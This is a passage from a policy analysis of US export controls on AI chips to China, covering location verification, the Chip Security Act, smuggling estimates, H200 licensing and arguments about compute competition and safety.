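- It began asking "neoclouds", companies that buy AI chips and rent out the computing power, for lists of their customers before allocating chips to them. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, relays this from The Information.
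- It announced physical inspections of overseas sites, which Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, describes.
- It created the post of compliance chief, reporting to Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

McGuire, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the December hearings pointed to a massive compliance failure inside Nvidia and showed the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies. This is a good objection to voluntary checks. The CNAS proposal partly answers it by having BIS verify what the companies do, but BIS would need the staff to do this.

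### Notice of large transfers

BIS usually doesn't know who owns an exported chip after the first sale. Grunewald and Fist proposed requiring the owner to notify BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips changed hands or moved within any three-month period, if the transfer involved a foreign place or company. They modelled their draft regulation on an existing rule for thermal cameras. The previous owner would have until the end of the following month to send BIS each chip's serial number, the names and addresses of the new owner and the site, and a note of any chips declared lost.

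The distributor of the 2,400 H100s that went through Malaysia would have reported selling them to the shell company. The shell company would then have had to report shipping them to China, and presumably wouldn't have. But BIS would have had a name, an address and 2,400 serial numbers, and could have asked to see the chips.

Smugglers can copy serial numbers onto other equipment, and some reportedly have, so the register would work better alongside a technical check of the chips' location. The threshold would also miss small vendors. The average vendor in the news reports that CNAS collected sold about 50 chips a quarter, too few to require a notice, though a distributor supplying several such vendors would have had to file one.

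BIS can now get some of this information from the licence applications it has required since November 2026 for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. But an application doesn't show where the chips are a year later.

### How location verification works

Grunewald and Fist want chip designers to add a feature that lets an owner prove roughly where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Nothing travels faster than light, so the time sets an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server.

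Suppose that a company near Kuala Lumpur has bought some chips, and a trusted server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them after 8 milliseconds. The signal had to go there and back, so each leg took at most 4 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the chip is at most

4 × 200 = 800 kilometres away.

Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,200 kilometres from Singapore. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there or anywhere on the mainland.

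If the reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, a range that includes both Kuala Lumpur and southern China. The chip may have gone to Shenzhen, or the network in Malaysia may be slow. Reply times can therefore prove that a chip is outside China, if they are short enough, but not that it is inside.

The owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore describes the method as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best. Light in fibre covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond, so even a small network delay reduces accuracy. Twenty miles is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not to confirm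 that a chip is still in the building its owner reported.

The test has two other weaknesses. It locates whatever device holds the secret key, so someone who extracted the key could send the chip to China and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to reply in its place. A chip without power also can't reply. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, notes that timing checks don't work while chips are in transit or storage, which is when a smuggler moves them. The owner of a chip that has stopped replying can say that it is broken or still in its box, and someone then has to check in person.

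### CSET's comparison with inspections

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET compared location verification with the alternatives in *Tracking AI Chips* (October 2026). As Feldgoise explained to Tavenner, they required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They considered physical, mail and video inspections, inventory software and several kinds of geolocation. Only physical inspections and the timing method met all four criteria. The others did not meet the security criterion.

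They simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than the timing method. This result is unlikely to depend on any one assumption about prices or smuggling rates. However, the comparison covers only value for money, and the cheaper timing method can still miss chips that an inspector would find.

Feldgoise says the timing method has serious limitations and wants inspections to supplement it, especially when results are suspicious. He expects it to give BIS leads and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling it would deter. His assessment seems about right. A missing reply is weak evidence against any one owner, but if 500 chips from the same order stop replying in the same week, BIS has a lead for its one officer in Southeast Asia to investigate.

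### Objections to location verification

The chip industry's main objection has been that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in November Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own representatives had said "yeah, of course we can do this" in technical discussions. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster cosponsors the bill, so he is not a neutral witness, but his account became much more believable on November 30, when Nvidia told overseas cloud companies to use a tool of this kind.

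Cost is a weaker objection. IAPS found that designers could implement the method purely in software, and estimated that setting up and maintaining such a system would cost under $1 million. Grunewald and Fist expect that a firmware update could add it to chips already in use. Investigating chips that fail the test would cost more because it requires staff and travel.

Critics also worry about surveillance and security, and some compare the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in back door for the US government. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that companies would hold the location data and notify the authorities only with credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Grunewald and Fist add that a timing check gives the chip designer no access to the owner's other data.

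These replies address concerns about surveillance better than concerns about security. Any new software on a chip can contain flaws, and a foreign buyer has to trust that a compulsory update does only what Nvidia says. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* raises the worry that built-in controls would make foreign buyers trust American chips less and help competitors. Buyers who switched to Chinese chips in mid-2025 would have given up a lot of performance, as Grunewald and Fist estimated that the best American chip was two to three times as good for training as the best Chinese one. The worry will grow if that gap narrows.

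Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects more broadly that the bill doesn't fit the way companies build, deploy and move chips. This is a fair criticism of anyone who expects a complete map of the world's chips, but it is weaker if the aim is to find large smuggling operations, which doesn't require BIS to locate every chip.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's software

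Senator Tom Cotton introduced the location verification bill, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025. The original version would have required location verification on restricted chips within six months and required exporters to tell BIS if a chip could no longer be verified as outside the countries of concern.

The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 is looser. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" and lets it choose which kind, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The options include timing checks and "periodic on-site audits or inventories." Rehman points out that "periodic" doesn't mean random, and that owners who know when an inspector is coming can prepare, as smugglers reportedly have.

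The bill is close to becoming law. On December 3, 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. McGuire expects all three to pass by the end of the year.

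According to Faisal, the act would direct the Commerce Department to require "location tracking or inventory monitoring". CSET judged inventory software insecure, so unless the final text is stricter, the department could comply with the law by choosing a method that smugglers can defeat.

Nvidia was the first to act, announcing on November 30 that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, its free tool for data centres (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes (2026) reports in *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* that the tool uses signal delay and server data to assess whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 chips. That is fewer than the median CNAS estimate of chips smuggled in 2024. Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement.

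The tool resembles what Grunewald and Fist proposed, but they wanted the feature on every controlled chip, while Nvidia requires it for only one kind of customer. The requirement could catch a real cloud company that diverts some of its chips, but it would do much less to stop a shell company that buys from a reseller and never deals with Nvidia, which is the more common way of smuggling in the CNAS model.

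Nvidia made the announcement the day before House lawmakers questioned Huang, and the Chip Security Act was likely to pass. Those pressures are enough to explain the timing, and no public evidence connects the decision to the CNAS paper.

### Informants and intelligence agencies

Grunewald and Fist propose paying whistleblowers to report chip smuggling, because the people most likely to know about a deal are those who work on it, such as a salesperson at a server maker or a technician at a data centre. They model this on the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the resulting penalty. Since 2010 the programme has paid 444 people more than $2.2 billion and helped the government impose at least $7 billion in penalties.

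An informant whose tip led to a $200 million penalty would receive $20 million to $60 million on the same terms. Foreigners would also be eligible, which is essential when the broker and warehouse are in Malaysia. Grunewald and Fist suggest paying only for violations worth at least $1 million, so that minor tips don't overwhelm BIS.

They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty. Americans already bring such suits, known as qui tam lawsuits, against companies that defraud the government. In fiscal year 2022, these suits accounted for about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion recovered under the False Claims Act. The Justice Department could take over a case, but if it declined, the individual could continue alone. That would suit export enforcement well, since a shortage of investigators is much of the problem.

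The Senate bill of April 2025 covers only the whistleblower programme, which it would fund from penalties. It is not one of the three chip bills attached to the defence bill, so rewards for informants still depend on separate legislation.

The intelligence proposal needs no new law. Grunewald and Fist want the director of national intelligence to make export enforcement a top priority for collection, and to set up a joint team of intelligence analysts and BIS staff. The team would map smuggling networks, estimate how many chips are being smuggled and warn BIS of shipments about to leave. BIS already has an intelligence unit, but its main job is to inform decisions on licence applications, which smugglers don't file. The government keeps its intelligence priorities largely secret, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it has adopted the proposal.

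### Which aim each tool serves

At the end of their paper, Grunewald and Fist state their purpose: "To protect America's compute advantage over the PRC". Location verification as they describe it closely fits this competition argument, because it checks whether a chip is in China or another prohibited country. A chip in Malaysia passes the check every month, even if the person renting it is in Beijing or someone is using it to train a model that can help design pathogens.

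The same signals could also serve the safety argument, because a government that wants to supervise dangerous training first has to know where the large clusters of chips are. Regulators would have to require owners to confirm that their chips were at a declared site, not merely outside China. A precision of 20 miles would be enough to show that 10,000 chips had left the area, but not what they were doing while there.

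The notification rule comes closer to what a safety regulator would need, because it would record who owns large numbers of chips and where the chips are, whatever the owner's nationality. But it would leave out chips that American companies buy and keep in the United States, where much of the most advanced AI development takes place. It also doesn't count loans and leases as changes of ownership, so BIS wouldn't learn who was renting the chips or what they were using them for.

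A larger budget, better intelligence and paid informants would help BIS enforce any export rules, including safety conditions on foreign buyers like those the Biden administration's diffusion framework would have imposed. These measures would do nothing about an American laboratory that trained a dangerous model on chips it had bought legally in the United States. An employee who reported the laboratory would get no reward, because the report would not concern an export violation.

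## The competition argument: keeping more compute than China

Grunewald and Fist want to "protect America's compute advantage", but Janet Egan explains more fully why that advantage matters. CNAS (2025) summarises her report on global compute as arguing that keeping or even expanding the chip controls could preserve American leadership in AI.

### The argument step by step

The competition argument has four steps:

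1. Developers with more compute build better models and can serve more users.
2. China has far less compute than the United States because it can't get enough good chips.
3. The export controls cause much of that shortage.
4. A lead in AI has military and economic value.

Few people dispute the first step, but estimates of China's shortage vary with what people count. Epoch AI estimated that in early 2025 the United States had 74.4 percent of the world's AI compute, and countries other than the United States and China had 11.5 percent. That leaves 14.1 percent for China, so the United States had about 5.3 times as much. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* counts chips instead, and estimates that the United States had 14.3 million at the end of 2025 and China had 4.6 million, about a threefold lead. The two estimates are compatible because the American chips are better on average.

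Prices also point to a shortage. By October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan in mainland China, about three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

It is harder to show how much of the shortage comes from the controls, because nobody can observe what China would have bought without them. The best evidence is the licence applications. Once the United States began to accept them, companies asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China in about six months, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Applying takes little effort, so real demand was probably lower, but it was clearly large. Since then, Beijing has caused part of the shortage by restricting imports.

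Mast and House Intelligence Committee chair Rick Crawford (2026) said after a classified briefing in April that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage". Outsiders can give this statement little weight, because both men favour tighter controls and the evidence is secret.

The military part of the argument depends on how easily AI moves from Chinese companies to the Chinese army. Egan and James Sanders cite a CSET study of the organisations that had won more than one AI contract from the army. Nearly three-quarters were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. Egan and Sanders add that American companies also do AI work for their military, and that the Pentagon has contracts worth $800 million with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The economic part is that Chinese companies with spare chips could build data centres in other countries, and their customers there might find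 it hard to switch back to American technology.

CSIS objects to comparing national totals at all. It argues that the decisive question is whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match the best American laboratories. A government that controls where chips go could do this with a fifth of America's compute, if it were willing to leave other users short of chips. This is a good objection to using the totals to predict which country will have the best model. It matters less for the economic part of the argument, since serving millions of customers takes a lot of chips, wherever those chips are.

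### How many H200s the January 2026 rule allowed

The competition argument had its first big test in January 2026, when BIS began to consider licences for the H200 case by case. BIS capped shipments of each type of chip to China at half what American customers had bought. President Trump then put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and a similar AMD chip, the MI325X. Every chip had to pass through a US testing laboratory before going to China, which let the government collect its share as an import tariff. This probably helped it avoid the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

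Egan and Sanders estimated the size of the cap in CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026):

- Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by the end of 2025.
- American customers had bought about 85 percent of them, or 1.7 million.
- Half of 1.7 million is 850,000.

AMD had sold MI325Xs with as much computing power as 97,000 H200s. Including them gives

(2,000,000 + 97,000) × 0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 890,000 H200-equivalents.

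Egan and Sanders expected Chinese factories to make chips equivalent to about 390,000 H200s in 2026, less than half of the 890,000. They wrote that the 890,000 would have about twice the capacity of the world's largest data centre, and almost as much compute as OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. They concluded that China could use them to train models as good as the best American ones.

The American half of the calculation is fairly robust. Epoch AI's data put combined sales of the H100 and H200 at 4.3 million, and Egan and Sanders inferred the H200's share from its release date. If they were wrong by half a million chips, the cap would change by about 210,000. The 85 percent is based on where AI supercomputers were located in early 2025, not on records of H200 sales. The 2 million also includes any H200s already smuggled into China, but subtracting 200,000 of those would lower the cap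 by only 85,000.

The Chinese figure of 390,000 is much less certain, because it is the average of two very different estimates. The research firm SemiAnalysis expected China to make 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips. Bloomberg expected 600,000, plus 100,000 of the newer 910D. Egan and Sanders treated a 910D as equal to an H100, which does as many operations a second as an H200. To get an average of 390,000, they must have counted each 910C as about three-quarters of an H200. The SemiAnalysis estimate then equals about 230,000 H200s and Bloomberg's about 550,000, so the cap was between 1.6 and 3.9 times a year's Chinese production.

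The comparison is also between a one-time allowance and yearly output. American companies had mostly stopped buying H200s, so the cap would hardly grow, while Chinese factories would make more chips every year. But the administration could raise the cap at any time. Egan and Sanders calculated that China could get the equivalent of 2.3 million H200s if BIS licensed every type of chip the rule made eligible.

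### What BIS licensed and what China received

AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that BIS approved 879,000 chips from December 2025 through May 2026, almost exactly the number Egan and Sanders had calculated. The two figures use slightly different units, chips and H200-equivalents, but BIS may well have licensed up to its own cap.

The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31 percent of the chips approved. The rule required exporters to certify that military-linked users would not get access to the chips. Egan and Sanders had called its safeguards almost entirely unenforceable, because chips can change hands inside China and Chinese law obliges companies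 to assist the military. The approvals also suggest that BIS did not treat the Pentagon's list as a reason to refuse.

Few of the chips reached the mainland:

- In May 2026 the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any.
- In July Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).
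- In August ByteDance, which owns TikTok, and Tencent had each received about 10,000, by the account in Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that each company could buy up to 100,000 but had to keep most of them outside the mainland.
- In early November about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in.
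- On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping the licensed chips. She gave no reason.

Kress also put Nvidia's licensed sales to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the 600,000 chips reportedly stockpiled in Hong Kong. For $2.4 billion to cover them all, each would have to cost $4,000, far too little for an H200. At $25,000 each, it would cover 96,000. Nvidia may have sold the rest in other quarters or not yet recorded the sales, or the anonymous sources for the 600,000 figure may be wrong.

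Egan and Sanders noted in January that Beijing was sending mixed signals about H200s. Customs officials reportedly told agents that the chips could not enter, while technology companies heard that they should buy them only when necessary. Beijing's stance turned out to matter more than the American cap. In July, Chinese officials told companies that they could get limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should prefer Chinese chips for running models.

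Smuggling was probably a much larger source of American chips. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, report that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is 750,000 to a million chips if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The authors work at SemiAnalysis, which sells the underlying data, so outsiders can check only part of it. Their public evidence is that China records 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Much of that gap is ordinary, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it shipped them. But servers that went through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and normally only AI servers cost that much.

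### From a compute gap to a lead in months

The compute gap is the ratio of American to Chinese compute. It is hard to judge whether a ratio of five or seven is large, so it helps to convert it into the time China would need to reach America's present level. The illustration below depends on strong assumptions.

Suppose that what a developer can achieve depends only on its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods. Each year, efficiency improves by a factor e (for efficiency, not the mathematical constant) and computing power by a factor g, at the same rates for both sides. If the leader has k times as much compute, the follower needs T years to catch up with where the leader is now, where

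(eg)^T = k, so T = ln k / ln(eg).

Egan and Sanders put the historical growth of American compute at about threefold a year, which gives g = 3. For efficiency, the halving time of eight months in Egan's 2025 report is a factor of 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8 a year, or roughly 3. A sevenfold gap is then worth

ln 7 / ln 9 ≈ 0.89 years, or about 11 months.

Doubling the gap adds about four months, whether it goes from two to four or from eight to sixteen, but the second doubling takes many more chips. Each additional month therefore takes more chips as the gap grows.

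The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how the policies so far have affected the American lead. If Epoch AI's median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about a third of China's compute, the total was around 2 million. If Beijing had let in all the chips under the H200 rule, another 890,000 would have raised that total by 45 percent and cut the lead by about two months. If only 100,000 H200s reached the mainland, they cut it by about a week. Without the smuggled third, China would have been about two months further behind, so smuggling has probably shortened the lead by as much as the H200 rule would have with all the chips let in.

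These effects are modest, and the formula may exaggerate them because it ignores copying. Chinese developers can read American papers, and they can "distil" an American model by training their own on its answers, which takes much less compute than developing the same abilities independently. The formula predicts a lag of about nine months from the 5.3-fold gap in early 2025, but DeepSeek's R1 was little more than four months behind o1. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the lag could now reach nine months as export controls tighten and American companies crack down on distillation. That is closer to the formula's prediction, but it is only a forecast.

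The length of the lead in months also depends on how fast AI is improving. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, a sevenfold gap would be worth only seven months. The United States' lead in capability would be no smaller, because each month would bring more progress.

### What stricter enforcement could add

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds published on December 2, 2026, estimates how the gap would change under two American policies. In the strict scenario, the United States stops smuggling, restricts remote access and withdraws the H200 licences, which widens the gap from 6x to 12x in 2027. In the transactional scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud companies, and the gap peaks at 7x in 2027 and then shrinks.

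By 2030 the result depends heavily on how many chips China can make itself. The last column here applies the formula above to Rhodium's ratios:

| US policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030 | Approximate lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | Grows strongly | 3x | 6 months |
| Transactional | Grows weakly | 5x | 9 months |
| Strict | Grows strongly | 5x | 9 months |
| Strict | Grows weakly | 17x | 15 months |

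The conversion is approximate because the formula assumes that both sides grow at the same rate, which isn't true when the gap widens or narrows. By this estimate, strict enforcement adds roughly six months to the lead in 2030 if Chinese production does badly and roughly three if it does well.

Goujon and Reynolds think a muddle between the two scenarios is more likely than either one, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers disagree. They also conclude that either policy requires the United States to stop chip smuggling and unregulated remote access. Even an administration that wants to sell access to compute needs to do this, since Chinese companies have little reason to accept American terms if they can get the same chips without them.

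### Whether sales keep China dependent

Jensen Huang accepts that America should lead but thinks it should do so by selling chips to China. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market "is a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The idea is that Chinese developers who write software for Nvidia chips will find it costly to switch. The United States would then keep some influence over Chinese AI, and Nvidia would keep revenue that might otherwise go to Huawei.

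David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, has also opposed tighter limits, partly for a different reason. According to ArcaMax, he endorsed a post on X complaining that a House bill on chip licences would handicap Trump's ability to position the United States against China. This is an argument for leaving the president free to bargain, and accepting it does not require believing that chip sales make China dependent.

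In the CNAS article *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology*, Egan rejects the dependence argument. According to the summary on CNAS's site, policy shouldn't rest on the "illusion" that sales can trap China in the American technology ecosystem. She and Sanders think Beijing wants to keep domestic producers growing and be able to cut off American imports once it no longer needs them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* similarly argues from history that China lets foreign firms into its market only until it has acquired their technology.

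The H200 episode mostly supports Egan. The United States offered China good chips, and Beijing held most of them at the border because it didn't want to depend on them. But Huang is right that Chinese companies want Nvidia's products. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that the controls allow, with a total list price of over $35 billion. So the companies depend on Nvidia to some extent, and their government is trying to end that.

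Dependence also gives the United States limited leverage, because chips that Nvidia has delivered keep working for years whether or not Washington approves of what their owners do. The United States can threaten only to withhold future chips, and that threat weakens as China buys more. It also works only if American officials are willing to carry it out, which would mean imposing the export controls that Huang opposes.

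### Whether controls speed up Chinese chipmaking

Another objection is that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. If Alibaba can't buy from Nvidia, it has to buy from Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) warns that strict controls would shut American suppliers out of the high end of the world's largest chip market and let increasingly capable Chinese chips replace theirs. By August 2026, James reported that domestic chips had come to dominate the Chinese market.

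However, demand alone isn't enough to increase chip production. SemiAnalysis based its low forecast for Huawei on a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to the processor in an AI chip. A Chinese chipmaker with many more orders would still have run out of it. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make advanced chips. CNAS noted a Reuters report that China had apparently built a prototype of an extreme ultraviolet lithography system, which prints the smallest features on a chip. But it can take years to get from a prototype to a working factory.

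Beijing has also pursued self-reliance by pushing companies towards domestic chips, both when the United States refused to sell H200s and when it agreed to. If Beijing would spend the same money and impose the same import restrictions either way, American sales policy can't make much difference to the speed of Chinese chipmaking.

Under Rhodium's scenarios, the objection holds only if strict controls would make Chinese production grow strongly and a transactional policy would keep it weak. The gap in 2030 would then be 5x under either policy, and the United States would have given up billions in sales for a lead that was wider for only a few years before then. If production grows at the same rate under either policy, strict controls leave a larger gap in 2030. The evidence from 2026 favours the assumption of equal growth, though protected demand probably helps Chinese chipmakers somewhat.

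Frequent changes of policy may be worse than either course. China had time to see that it couldn't count on American chips, and then got a chance to buy more. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that these reversals also disrupt industrial planning in the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan. Washington needs those governments' help to keep chipmaking equipment out of China, so losing it could help Chinese chipmaking more than Huawei's extra sales would.

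### Why Chinese models do well with less compute

Many people doubt the competition argument because Chinese models are good. Bloomberg Intelligence measured their performance gap with US models at 6 percent in June 2026, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, had reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model programs largely by itself. By October the gap was around 3 percent, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily.

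A percentage on a benchmark doesn't convert into months. When the best models get nearly every question right, a weaker model can score almost as well and still fail at harder work that the test leaves out. The comparison also covers only publicly available models, and American companies may have better unreleased ones.

Good Chinese models also don't show what compute is worth, because their developers don't rely only on the chips they can buy legally. Crawford and Mast wrote that China keeps up through smuggling, distillation and remote access. If they are right, the gap is narrow partly because the controls leak, and better enforcement would widen it. Bloomberg's analysts gave another explanation, that Chinese firms use compute more efficiently because they have less of it. This would make the controls less effective than the formula implies, because efficiency would grow faster in China.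 Both explanations are probably partly true, and benchmark scores can't show how much each contributes.

American compute can also help Chinese companies after they have trained their models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. A developer in Brazil, for example, might rent an American server to run a free Chinese model. The United States would earn money from the server but lose some of the influence that Egan expects from leadership in compute, and controls on chip exports to China would not prevent this.

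### What a lead of several months is worth

If the controls add a few months to the American lead, the argument depends on how much those months matter. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argued in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026 that this depends on whether AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning systems far better than people at all intellectual work. If it is, they favour controls on every layer of the chip supply chain.

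A February 2026 Brookings commentary accepted this framing but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that AI progress had stalled, that the leading models were becoming hard to tell apart, and that future gains would come from useful applications. On that view, a few extra months at the frontier bring little benefit, so the United States may as well sell the chips.

The plateau did not happen, and AI capabilities advanced quickly during the rest of 2026. By December, Goujon and Reynolds thought AI systems able to build their own successors without human help might be near. They describe the main dispute as whether such systems would give the leader a decisive advantage or improve gradually, as earlier ones did. If the advantage were decisive, a six-month lead could settle the competition, because the leader's models would improve too fast for anyone else's to catch up. If progress were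 gradual, the follower would have the same systems six months later.

Brookings' reasoning also leaves out the compute used to run models after they are trained. Even if all models were equally good, a country with seven times the compute could run seven times as many copies of them. With more copies, an army could analyse more satellite images or search more software for weaknesses, and companies could automate more work. These advantages grow in proportion to compute, don't require superintelligence, and remain when the trailing country catches up with last year's best model.

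So the competition argument supports keeping more computing capacity than China better than it supports staying many months ahead. A further question is whether American developers would get the chips that China doesn't, since CNAS (2026) finds that manufacturing capacity limits how many anyone can buy. A lead of many months matters most if AI development is about to accelerate, or if American developers would use the time to proceed more carefully.

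## The safety argument: slowing the spread of dangerous capabilities

A delay of a few months can be useful even to someone who doesn't care which country is ahead. If a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, every month before amateurs get it gives vaccine makers and health agencies more time to prepare. CNAS authors have used arguments like this since 2023, usually briefly and alongside the competition argument.

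People who defend chip controls on grounds of safety may be claiming any of three things:

- Denial: the controls keep AI that is useful for weapons from a hostile state.
- Non-proliferation: the controls limit how many states, companies and groups can build dangerous systems.
- Slowdown: the controls slow the most advanced AI everywhere, including in the United States.

The denial argument is hard to separate from competition, because the harm it seeks to prevent is a better-armed rival, and it wouldn't apply to an American laboratory doing the same work. The non-proliferation and slowdown arguments don't depend on rivalry in this way.

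### What CNAS authors wrote from 2023 to 2025

*Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, published in Foreign Policy in June 2023, argued for denying China advanced chips. It cited reports that blacklisted Chinese organisations, including the country's top nuclear weapons laboratory, had got restricted chips by smuggling them and renting them through the cloud. It argued that the United States could still put up "significant barriers" to China's use of advanced computing for "a new generation of dangerous military applications".

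*The Cloud Can Solve America's AI Problems*, published in Foreign Policy in October 2023, called the controls "too leaky" to be a reliable way of slowing the spread of high-risk AI systems. Someone who can't buy chips can smuggle or rent them, or skip the training by stealing a model or adapting an open-source one. The article also warned that such a broad ban, which covers even harmless commercial buyers, could end American chip companies' dominance and so weaken "a key lever for AI governance". This is a safety reason for narrower controls, because Washington can govern AI through chips only while companies it can regulate make most of them.

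CNAS's first smuggling paper followed on October 24, 2023. Fist and Grunewald named two dangerous capabilities they considered relevant to export controls: scientific research that could be turned into biological or chemical weapons, and cyberattacks that an AI system carries out by itself. Their sources on biology included *Delay, Detect, Defend*, in which Kevin Esvelt discusses how to prepare for a future where thousands of people could release new pandemics. This is a concern about proliferation because the danger depends on how many people have the capability.

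But the paper's standard for how many smuggled chips would be too many came from the competition argument. China needs enough chips for several laboratories to "keep pace with U.S. AI progress", so Fist and Grunewald wanted to hold smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, well below what one laboratory needs. They presented non-proliferation as an extra benefit of the same measures, which would help keep chips from rogue states and dangerous non-state actors. They also preferred measures that would work in any country, because Russia, terrorists or criminals might buy smuggled chips too.

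Their main proposal, a register of exported chips with random inspections, shows how different these aims are in practice. Suppose that S chips are on the register and smugglers have taken N of them. One random inspection misses the smuggled chips with probability 1 − N/S, and n inspections all miss them with probability (1 − N/S)^n. To have a probability p of finding at least one, BIS therefore needs

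n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − N/S).

With a million registered chips, 10,000 of them smuggled and p = 0.9, this gives 229 inspections. Doing that every six months would take about 460 inspections a year, which BIS could manage. But a terrorist group or small state might want only 100 chips. Finding one of them with the same confidence would take about 23,000 inspections every six months, or 46,000 a year, and even the largest version of the programme could handle only 30,000. BIS could use random inspections to find out whether China was assembling a large training cluster, but would probably miss a small group's chips.

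Export controls are also less able to deny China capabilities that take few chips to develop. CNAS's *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (February 2024), a response to BIS's October 2023 interim final rule, asked the agency for an explicit strategy. BIS wanted to keep China from using AI for military planning, surveillance, weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons. Training a leading general-purpose model took thousands to tens of thousands of controlled chips, so enforcement had a fair chance of working. But a leading specialised model, for writing code or predicting protein sequences, took only tens to hundreds, and a developer could train one fairly cheaply on gaming cards that the rules didn't cover. Some of the weapons work that BIS feared most may need only specialised models.

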